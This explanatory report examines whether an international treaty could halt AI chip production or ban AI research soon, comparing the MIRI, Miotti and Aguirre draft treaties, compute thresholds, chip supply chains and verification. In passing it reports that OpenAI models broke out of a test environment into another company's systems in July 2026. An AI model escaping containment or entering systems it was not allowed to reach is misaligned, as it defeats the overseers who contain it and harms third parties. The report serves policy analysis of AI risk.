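# Could an international treaty halt AI chip production or ban AI research in the near term?

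## The question and the conditions a halt would have to meet

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several AI companies say they are trying to. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to stop them by treaty until someone can show that the attempt is safe. Their proposals target the specialised chips, very large training runs and research that AI development depends on. One detailed draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects ASI to cause human extinction if it arrives soon. Koonin (2026), a former US Under Secretary for Science now at the Hoover Institution, calls a comprehensive treaty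 futile in *Regulating AI Development*.

Whether governments could agree on, verify and enforce such a treaty within a few years is a separate question from whether they should. A person can consistently favor a halt without thinking it achievable, or the reverse.

### What goes into an AI model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by feeding data to a network and letting an algorithm adjust them whenever the output is wrong. This process is called training, and the term includes any later rounds that improve the model. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip.

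According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. A later stage, which adapts the model to particular uses, takes less computing but a lot of labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The data come largely from the open internet, so the inputs a government might hope to control are chips, algorithms and skilled people.

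An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common in mid-2025, cost around $30,000 and needs the power and cooling of a data centre. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates this by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform each second by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion. By this measure, Amazon's Trainium2 equals about two-thirds of an H100. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million.

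A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is measured by how many it uses. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. One H100 chip working at its rated speed would need about 8,000 years to do that many. A hundred thousand of them would need 29 days, or about two months at the 50 per cent utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. Chips are of interest for a halt because nobody currently trains a frontier model without an enormous number of working ones.

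### Four measures that people call "stopping AI"

A production halt is an agreed stop to the manufacture of new AI chips. In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Harpaz (2026), a technology executive, proposes such a halt without restrictions on algorithms or training runs, arguing that governments cannot stop ideas from spreading but could easily spot a chip factory. Harpaz concedes that the clusters already running might be enough to train something dangerous. The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* addresses that risk by proposing to eliminate existing chips and the factories as well.

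A cap on training runs prohibits any run above a set number of FLOP, called the compute threshold, and need not restrict chip production. Campaigners have circulated drafts of such a cap since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* appeared. The draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* limits AI development, but its commentary on chip production gives sales of AI chips within member states a presumption of approval. A cap by itself also doesn't restrict research, so a scientist could find a way to get the same capability from a third of the FLOP without breaking the rules.

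A research ban is a legal prohibition on work that makes general AI models more capable. The closest thing to one before the US Congress is the bill summarised in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The summary does not include a halt to chip manufacture. The bill is an imperfect example of a research ban because it bans projects and products, and may not cover a theorist with a new idea.

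Pacing is milder than any of these. It means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it, and it doesn't require a treaty. In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three US state AI laws asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves. One company can also act alone for a while. OpenAI paused its model training after a security breach in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

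### How a treaty comes to bind anyone

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever it is called. A multilateral treaty has more than two parties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) describes the usual steps. Negotiators agree on a text, and the participating states adopt it, normally by a two-thirds vote if this happens at a conference. Governments then sign the treaty. For most major treaties, signing does not yet bind them to the terms, but it does oblige them not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, and the period between signing and ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws.

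Even after states ratify a treaty, it binds none of them until it enters into force. Multilateral treaties commonly require a minimum number of ratifications for this, and some require particular kinds of state to be among them. For a treaty halting AI development, the required ratifications would almost certainly have to include those of the United States and China. Entry into force can take years. States concluded the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, in 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. States can move faster by applying a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, or by binding themselves through an exchange of notes, which they sometimes use to avoid a vote in the legislature.

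### "Near term" and "feasible"

"Near term" here means roughly one to five years, from late 2027 to late 2031. The treaty's purpose determines this window. Scher and colleagues want the halt in place before AI can automate AI research, and they cite independent experts whose median dates for that milestone run from 2028 to 2033.

People use "feasible" in three senses. A halt is technically sufficient if it would prevent ASI once governments carried it out. It is politically attainable if the governments that matter would accept it. It is attainable in time if they could accept it and put it into effect before ASI arrives. MIRI says its own draft would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now, but adds that the political will does not exist.

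Sceptics also switch between the senses. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* (2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa calls a pause "literally impossible" on the grounds that Elon Musk would never slow down. That is a forecast about one man's choices, which a law might override, and it doesn't affect whether inspectors could count chips. Silva's *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* defends a related philosophical distinction between obstacles that rule an outcome out and obstacles that only make it less likely. On this account, what is infeasible today may become feasible after people have worked on the obstacles.

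### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

Koonin makes most of the case against a near-term halt, and other authors make the rest. The case has six premises, and advocates of a halt reply to each one.

1. The controlled items cannot be contained. Chips are on sale commercially, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. When Washington restricted chip exports to China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones within a year, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* recounts. The answer on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is that only a few firms can make advanced AI chips and only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes a machine they all need, so governments would have few places to watch.

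2. Nobody can check compliance. Bomb-making needs reactors or enrichment plants, whereas Koonin argues that a training run on rented machines looks from outside like a weather forecast. Advocates reply that frontier training needs more than 100,000 chips and the electricity of a small city, which satellites and inspectors can find.

3. Ideas cannot be banned. The main methods are in the open literature, and researchers in almost every country understand them. Scher and colleagues answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for laws, interviews and whistleblowers to restrain most of the work.

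4. Treaties are too slow. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, finds that the United Nations lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that its search for consensus waters texts down. The advocates' remedy is to write the text in advance and begin with cheap, early steps such as transparency measures.

5. Rival powers will not consent, or will consent and cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) hold that Beijing favours AI arms control precisely because it means to break the rules while Americans obey them. To this the advocates say that leaders who believed ASI would kill their own people along with everyone else would have no reason to build it in secret.

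6. Nobody can stop a violator. In Koonin's reading of the nuclear record, restraint worked only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. The MIRI draft relies on sanctions first and, if those fail, on action to disrupt the offending project.

If all six premises are true, a treaty has no chance, but the sceptic's case does not need all six. Koonin also has a slightly separate worry that a halt would not last, because AI helps oncologists, farmers and teachers, and no government could resist so many beneficiaries for long.

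### Why the conditions hang together

Each premise, reversed, is a condition that a complete halt must meet, and the conditions depend on one another. If governments end chip production and cap training runs but leave research free, researchers can keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five, and satellites will not pick out a building with 400 chips in it. If governments instead ban research but let the factories run, developers can apply today's methods on more hardware. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that the world's stock of this hardware tripled in 2025. A production halt that ignored the chips already in use would leave enough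 for about 150 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

How much time a pause gains also depends on which countries join. The MIRI paper guesses that an American pause without China would gain around six months, and that a joint American–Chinese pause without the rest of the world would gain perhaps a couple of years.

A less ambitious halt would have to meet fewer conditions. Harpaz accepts that nobody can ban ideas, so he proposes halting chip production. A sceptic who establishes the third premise therefore rules out a complete halt but not his proposal.

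Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions gives the chance that all of them are met, but every factor after the first has to be a conditional probability, such as the chance that China consents given that the United States already has, or the chance that inspectors can do their work given that both governments want them to. These figures may be much higher than the ones a person would write down for each condition separately. Six conditions put at 50 per cent each multiply to 1.6 per cent, and the essay *Multiple Stage Fallacy* objects that this procedure can make almost anything look improbable, including things that go on to happen.

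A crisis is the clearest way for all six conditions to become more likely together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious AI disaster within the period, and that each condition has a 90 per cent chance of being met after a disaster and a 40 per cent chance without one. Each condition on its own then has a 50 per cent chance of being met. If the conditions are independent within each of the two cases, the chance that all six hold is about 11 per cent, seven times the result of simply multiplying six 50 per cent chances. Nearly all of that 11 per cent comes from the case where the disaster happens.

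Chatham House thinks durable rules for AI may have to wait for a crisis that makes inaction worse than coordination. Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and a week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask for a slowdown now.

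A single event could also make consent, inspection and enforcement all less likely, for example by convincing generals that AI decides wars. And a crisis that frightens governments into agreement may come late, when there are more chips to find and training a dangerous model takes fewer of them. Containment and checking would then be harder, even though consent would be easier to get.

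## What the draft treaties would prohibit

A few people have drafted treaties to halt AI. The longest draft, by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, has fifteen articles with a commentary on each and went through several versions in 2025. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) described the August version, in which nobody could keep more than eight H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which went online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raised the limit to sixteen and gave control to a new international agency. The November version kept the limit of sixteen but put the United States and China in charge. The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 has the same training limits as the November one.

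### Two governments in charge

Under Article I, each member promises not to develop or deploy ASI, and not to allow activities that bring it materially closer. The treaty defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI. In practice, the numerical limits therefore determine what is prohibited.

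An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training and keeps the definitions up to date. The council appoints the body's director-general for four years, and either government can veto the body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

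Other members would have very little say. A French company that wanted to train a mid-sized model in Lyon would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The United States and China could amend the treaty for all members by agreeing between themselves. Short-notice inspections need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, and the two would then have to rely on their own intelligence services.

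The If Anyone Builds It version spread power more widely. Its council had five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and it decided most questions by majority. A developer could go ahead with training if, within thirty days of its request, the agency neither answered nor gave notice that it needed longer. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that fewer vetoes make the rules quicker to change, and that the two leading AI powers will have an outsized say regardless of the text. That seems right as a description of power, and it is hard to imagine either government accepting a body in which countries such as Brazil and Belgium could outvote it. But the smaller council also means asking some 190 other states to accept rules that the two powers can rewrite.

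Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. International inspectors visit its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States, and the paper suggests a similar arrangement could cover its chip factories.

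### The limits on training and on chips

The agreement would forbid any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run that size at around a million dollars, so the ban would constrain start-ups and the richer universities as well as the giant AI companies.

A developer may train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP but must report the run beforehand and give inspectors supervised access to the code and data. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, which would help inspectors notice a forbidden new algorithm. The technical body can request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it objects to what it finds. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP don't require permission.

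A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, the further training a model receives after its main run. The draft treats all training on models that predate the agreement as post-training, because developers have already released the weights of many strong models. Governments cannot recover those copies, but they can try to limit how much people improve them. The technical body may also permit larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests.

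Article V would require any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own that many. A single server of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips exceeds this limit. Governments would have 120 days after entry into force to find all such clusters and bring them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it and use it remotely, as cloud customers do now. Chips would count together if they share a building, a fast connection or a task, so splitting a cluster up would not make it legal.

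### What sixteen chips can do in two years

The authors chose the chip limit to fit the training limits. At half the H100's rated 8-bit speed, a utilisation that they call realistic but optimistic, sixteen chips manage

16 × 1.979×10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58×10^16 FLOP per second.

At that speed, a legal, undeclared cluster could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days. Reaching the prohibited level, which is a hundred times higher, would require running the same job for two years. MIRI notes that a run of this length would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it.

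The limit on post-training is easier to break. Sixteen chips reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so a small group could exceed that limit with a downloaded model, without owning hardware it had to declare. Groups could also collude by combining sixteen of these sixteen-chip clusters, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 46 days if they could work together efficiently over ordinary connections. The draft would prohibit this and restrict research into the training methods that would make it practical, but MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably.

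A lower threshold would cover more hobbyists and be even harder to enforce. The paper describes finding a data centre with 100,000 chips as easy and one with 10,000 as probably still fairly easy. The difficulty is unclear at 1,000 chips, and detection may become quite difficult below 100. The paper leaves open a later return to a threshold of eight.

### Chip factories would stay open

Under Article VI of the agreement, factories may keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can follow each chip from the production line to a declared data centre. Production must stop only at factories where this tracking is not feasible or has not been set up, and it can resume once the technical body is satisfied. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the choice as monitoring or closure. No factory has such monitoring today, so if inspectors were not ready when the treaty took effect, Article VI as written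 would stop production temporarily, even though the agreement is not intended to stop it permanently.

The treaty would allow chip production to continue because people get a lot of value from running existing models, which takes chips that wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Access to chips is also an incentive to join, since members could own them under supervision while outsiders could not buy them. To prevent stockpiling, the council may cap annual output at a level that allows for replacement and modest growth.

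Scher and colleagues also give the argument against their own choice, which is that leaving chips in place could make breakout time short. Breakout time is how long a country would need to build ASI once it decided to ignore the agreement. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, at the same 50 per cent utilisation, performs 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so a member that expelled the inspectors from one such site could exceed the training limit the same day. If governments had instead scrapped the chips and the supply chain, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed, which would give the others years to intervene.

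They nevertheless prefer to keep the chips, because they think governments can track chips and check how they are used, and that the longer warning is not clearly worth losing everything people use AI for. Even a full ban on new AI chips would require inspectors to confirm that factories were making only other kinds.

The decision to permit chips is probably the most debatable in the draft. It makes the treaty much easier to accept for a government that wants to keep its chatbots and chip industry than the earlier essay's proposal to dismantle the whole supply chain. But safety then depends on inspectors who notice violations quickly and governments that act within weeks. As a backstop, Article VII requires chips to be switched off if nobody can verify what they are doing. The authors expect that, with today's verification technology, many data centres would need inspectors permanently on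 site or would have to shut down until better methods exist. Many chips could therefore be idle for the treaty's first years.

### Which models would be over the line

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below the compute used to train leading models. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025, and MIRI counts about 30 above 10^25, the first of which was OpenAI's GPT-4. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the limit, DeepSeek-R1 about four times, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, about five times. Grok 4 took roughly 500 times the limit. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so exact figures for the leading models of 2026 are hard to determine, but it is very unlikely that any of them used less than 10^24 FLOP.

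All of these models could stay in use, because the agreement doesn't ban running existing models. Today's chatbots and coding assistants would remain available, and developers could still adjust them within the post-training limit. But users would not get the next generation of models, because the agreement forbids new training above the limit.

The exemption rests on the authors' judgement in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI just by running. They write that if a model that is dangerous to run already exists when the treaty takes effect, governments would have to control inference as well, which is more invasive and much harder to check. The judgement now looks weak. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 would fall under the exemption as drafted. The version of the paper published that same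 month still offers to preserve access to current AI applications, which it describes as safe.

### How the other proposals differ

Miotti (2023) proposed the same ceiling two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Aguirre (2025) proposed one a thousand times higher in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A short public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence but gave no numerical limit. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures.

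| Proposal | What it forbids | Where oversight begins | Models that already exist | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Developing, owning or using systems above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI and ASI at any level | 10^21 FLOP | Forbidden above the ceiling | Until a new agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely |
| Aguirre | More than 10^27 FLOP behind any output, or running faster than 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second | Allowed under the caps | No end date; governments can adjust the caps |
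| Scher and colleagues | New training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | 10^22 FLOP | Allowed | Unlimited; the authors expect it might take decades |
| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | No level | No provision | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

Miotti and the MIRI team both set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, but their treaties would affect the public very differently. Miotti's draft would prohibit possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them, with no exception for older systems. GPT-4 was already over the ceiling when the draft appeared, so everyone using it would have had to stop. The draft does not limit chip production or research. The ceiling would be reviewed at least once a year, because it is expected to have to come down as algorithms improve. The treaty would enter into force sixty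 days after any two states ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. It could therefore take effect quickly, but that alone would achieve little.

Aguirre sets such a high cap because it is meant only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He doubts that a cap would also prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means autonomous AI that matches top human ability across the board, unless it were quite low. To prevent AGI, he relies on liability law. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once would be responsible for any harm the systems caused, whether or not anyone could prove negligence, and in some cases executives would be personally liable. Developers could avoid this liability by building something weaker, narrower or more passive. The idea is that companies would then decide for themselves that full AGI was a bad investment.

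Aguirre's second cap, which has no counterpart in the MIRI draft, limits how fast a finished system may run to very roughly the computing rate of 100,000 H100s. This would prevent a model from working thousands of times faster than the people supervising it. Grok 4's training used about half of the 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre's first cap would allow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs grow four to five times a year, and at that pace developers would pass the first cap about six months after Grok 4. No system had reached it in March 2025, but it may now constrain developers, or they may already have passed it.

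*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is more centralised. Aguirre says it would put all frontier development into a single international body, under strong international institutions, with categorical prohibitions instead of graduated ones. He endorses it too, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own.

The October 2025 statement is the most popular of these documents and the least detailed. Its signatories want the prohibition to last until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports the project. The statement does not specify who would measure this agreement, which training runs would be illegal or what would happen to a country that ignored the rule. Scher and colleagues offer their draft as one example of how such a prohibition could work in practice.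 Signing the statement does not commit anyone to that version, and a signatory might strongly object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

None of these proposals would unconditionally end AI chip manufacturing. Harpaz argues for an outright production halt in an essay, but advocates of a halt have not yet drafted it as a treaty.

### Are the numbers any good?

Nobody knows how much computing it takes to train an artificial superintelligence. MIRI acknowledges this, and Scher and colleagues call their own figures best guesses. Critics can therefore argue that the proposed limit on training compute is too high or too low.

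One complaint is that 10^24 FLOP is far too low. Companies have trained dozens of models above it without catastrophe, and when MIRI chose the number, it believed that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A low limit also makes cheating harder to spot, since a training run on 1,000 chips is much less noticeable than one on 100,000. MIRI replies by comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake. That is a good reason to be cautious, but it would support a limit of 10^23 just as well as 10^24.

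A better argument for the low ceiling is that training methods would improve before the agreement took effect, which MIRI imagined happening one to two years after it set the limits. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned above, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years would achieve what 9×10^24 would have achieved at the start, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 took. MIRI thinks recent progress has been faster than that. On this reasoning, the ceiling looks low only because people compare it with models trained by today's methods. However, a successful ban on research would stop the improvement and leave no need for a further margin.

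The opposite complaint is that the ceiling is too high, and MIRI more or less agrees that it is a gamble. Governments would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for ASI with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty starts, and that no secret research makes 10^22 enough, since nobody would monitor runs below that level. Forecasts can't show whether these limits are low enough. The "scaling laws" that companies use to plan large runs predict how well a model will guess missing text, but working out from this what the model can do in the world is guesswork. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, which they haven't. The draft instead lets the technical body correct mistakes by testing the models that developers train under supervision, seeing what a given amount of computing can now achieve, and lowering the limits if necessary.

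Another objection is that FLOP are a poor thing to limit. Cohere, which sells language models, argues in its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* that factors other than computing affect what a model can do, and that factors other than capability affect how much risk it poses. MIRI accepts much of this. A smaller training run with better data can produce a better model, and researchers understand the effects of post-training and of extra computing during use much less well than those of the main training run.

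MIRI defends limiting training compute as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Regulators would prefer to limit those capabilities directly, but they can measure them only in a trained model, which may by then be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate the FLOP before training starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the chips. MIRI adds that compute tracks capability more closely when algorithms aren't improving, and a working research ban would mostly stop them from improving. This is a reasonable defence of the MIRI draft, which includes such a ban, but a much weaker one of a cap on its own, like Miotti's, because the proxy would become less accurate every year and the annual conference in Geneva would have to keep adjusting the cap.

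The drafts count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a lawyer could argue that a modern training run contains very few FLOPs under this definition. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher. MIRI says more work is needed before the definitions are precise enough.

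### A treaty that no government has asked for

In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues still conceded that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, everyone would forgo useful advances, inspections might leak secrets, and some of the new powers could help authoritarian rulers. They think all of this is better than a race towards ASI, and they expect leaders who came to share their view of the danger to agree.

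MIRI replies to the charge of unrealism that a lack of political will is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change things here too. Such shifts do happen, but plenty of other policies never gained support, and those are rarely remembered as examples. MIRI also doesn't expect states to adopt the full draft without earlier steps towards it.

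## Stopping the production of AI chips

Advocates of a production halt are right that only a few companies make nearly all AI chips, in factories that nobody could hide. It is less clear how much a halt would achieve, because China has its own chip industry and chips already sold would keep working for years.

### From design to server

An AI chip starts as a design, usually by an American company. Voronoi's *Ranked* covers five designers, which together shipped 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia accounted for 65.5 per cent of these, Google for about 22 per cent, AMD and Amazon for about 5 per cent each, and Huawei, the only Chinese company among them, for about 3 per cent. Google's partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

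The four American designers order nearly all their processors from TSMC in Taiwan, which makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips. TSMC builds each processor in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer, using light to print the circuit patterns. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that can print with it. Most of the other tools in the factory come from the United States and Japan.

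Waiting for data slows a processor down, so makers surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts HBM at about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's parts. The four American designers bought nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025.

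TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging, setting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries thousands of short connections. The same four designers use 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's capacity for this. Finally, companies such as Supermicro and Dell in the United States and Asus in Taiwan build the packaged chips into servers. This last step would be a poor place to impose a halt because so many firms can do it.

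Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could therefore stop nearly all production outside China by themselves, and the effect would show within months. Dutch and Japanese consent would help a halt last. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has, at least until they needed parts or repairs that only ASML can supply, but nobody could build a new advanced factory elsewhere.

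A ban on making AI chips would be much easier to enforce than most bans, because nobody can make advanced processors in a shed the way people can distil spirits. A secret supply would also be hard to set up, as the current shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shows. All three makers have effectively sold out, Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the ASML machines to go in them. If some of the world's richest companies can't get more memory with such offers, a covert project is unlikely to get it unnoticed.

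Because chip production is so concentrated, the cost of a halt would also fall heavily on the countries that have to agree to it. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia, excluding state-owned firms.

### China's own chips

China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines and makes its processors with older equipment. Huawei, its main customer for AI chips, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.5 per cent of Nvidia's total. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites an unconfirmed report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, has a target of 500,000 AI chips for the same year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

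The Chinese chips are also harder to use because their software is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Huawei does run a large data centre on its own chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

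Analysts disagree about how many chips China could make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that Huawei can't produce at scale because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking tools. The two views are easier to reconcile when memory supply is considered, because a processor without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is not much use for AI, and the Ascend 910C still uses HBM stacks from SK Hynix and Samsung. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American controls closed that market. If governments spent a year openly negotiating a production halt, there would probably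 be stockpiling on a larger scale.

Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory is set to widen from nearly three times to nine times. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei will produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Huawei plans to catch up without better lithography by stacking processor circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip made that way isn't due until 2030. On these estimates, China will depend on foreign suppliers for large-scale production through most of the near term.

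However, comparisons with Nvidia matter much less once Nvidia has stopped production. At its late-2025 rate, Huawei could make enough chips for a new cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents every ten weeks. Losing Korean memory would slow it down, perhaps severely for a year or two, but it would be the only large producer left and would have a strong incentive to fix the problem. A production halt therefore also needs China's consent. China's dependence on foreign suppliers gives other governments time to get that consent, and probably some bargaining power.

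### What counts as an AI chip

An AI chip has a lot of circuitry for multiplying tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does, and very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), to supply it with data. Phone processors have only a little of this circuitry and no HBM, so they are easy to distinguish from AI chips, as are ordinary server processors. Gaming cards are harder to distinguish because they use the same kind of processor as data-centre GPUs, with cheaper memory.

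Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its products to fit American export rules. The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule used a score called total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and the main limit was 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored slightly over the limit, so Nvidia made a slower version for China.

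Nvidia also designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but plenty of fast memory, so it runs trained models well. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth before the US government required a licence for it too in April 2025.

A treaty with a simple speed limit would have the same problem. A chip scoring just under 4,800 has 30 per cent of an H100's speed, so a developer could replace 100,000 H100s with about 330,000 legal chips, at greater cost and with more wiring. A lower limit would start to cover gaming cards and, if lowered far enough, laptops.

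They could instead stop all production on the most advanced lines, but that would be very expensive. The four American designers took only about 11 per cent of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and network equipment, so the world would have to do without new models of these products.

A ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) looks much better. Manufacturers produce it almost exclusively for AI, so a ban would affect few other industries, and the makers could probably convert some production lines to ordinary memory. Designers could still get around the ban by keeping a chip's working memory on the processor itself, as Cerebras and Groq already do in the AI chips they sell. A treaty would have to cover those chips as well, but they are a small part of the market, and both companies depend on TSMC or Samsung to make them.

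Regulators can also put the burden of proof on manufacturers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes American rules that require chipmakers and packagers to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. The rules allow only a few ways to rebut this presumption. A treaty could adopt the same approach so that negotiators would not have to foresee every possible design.

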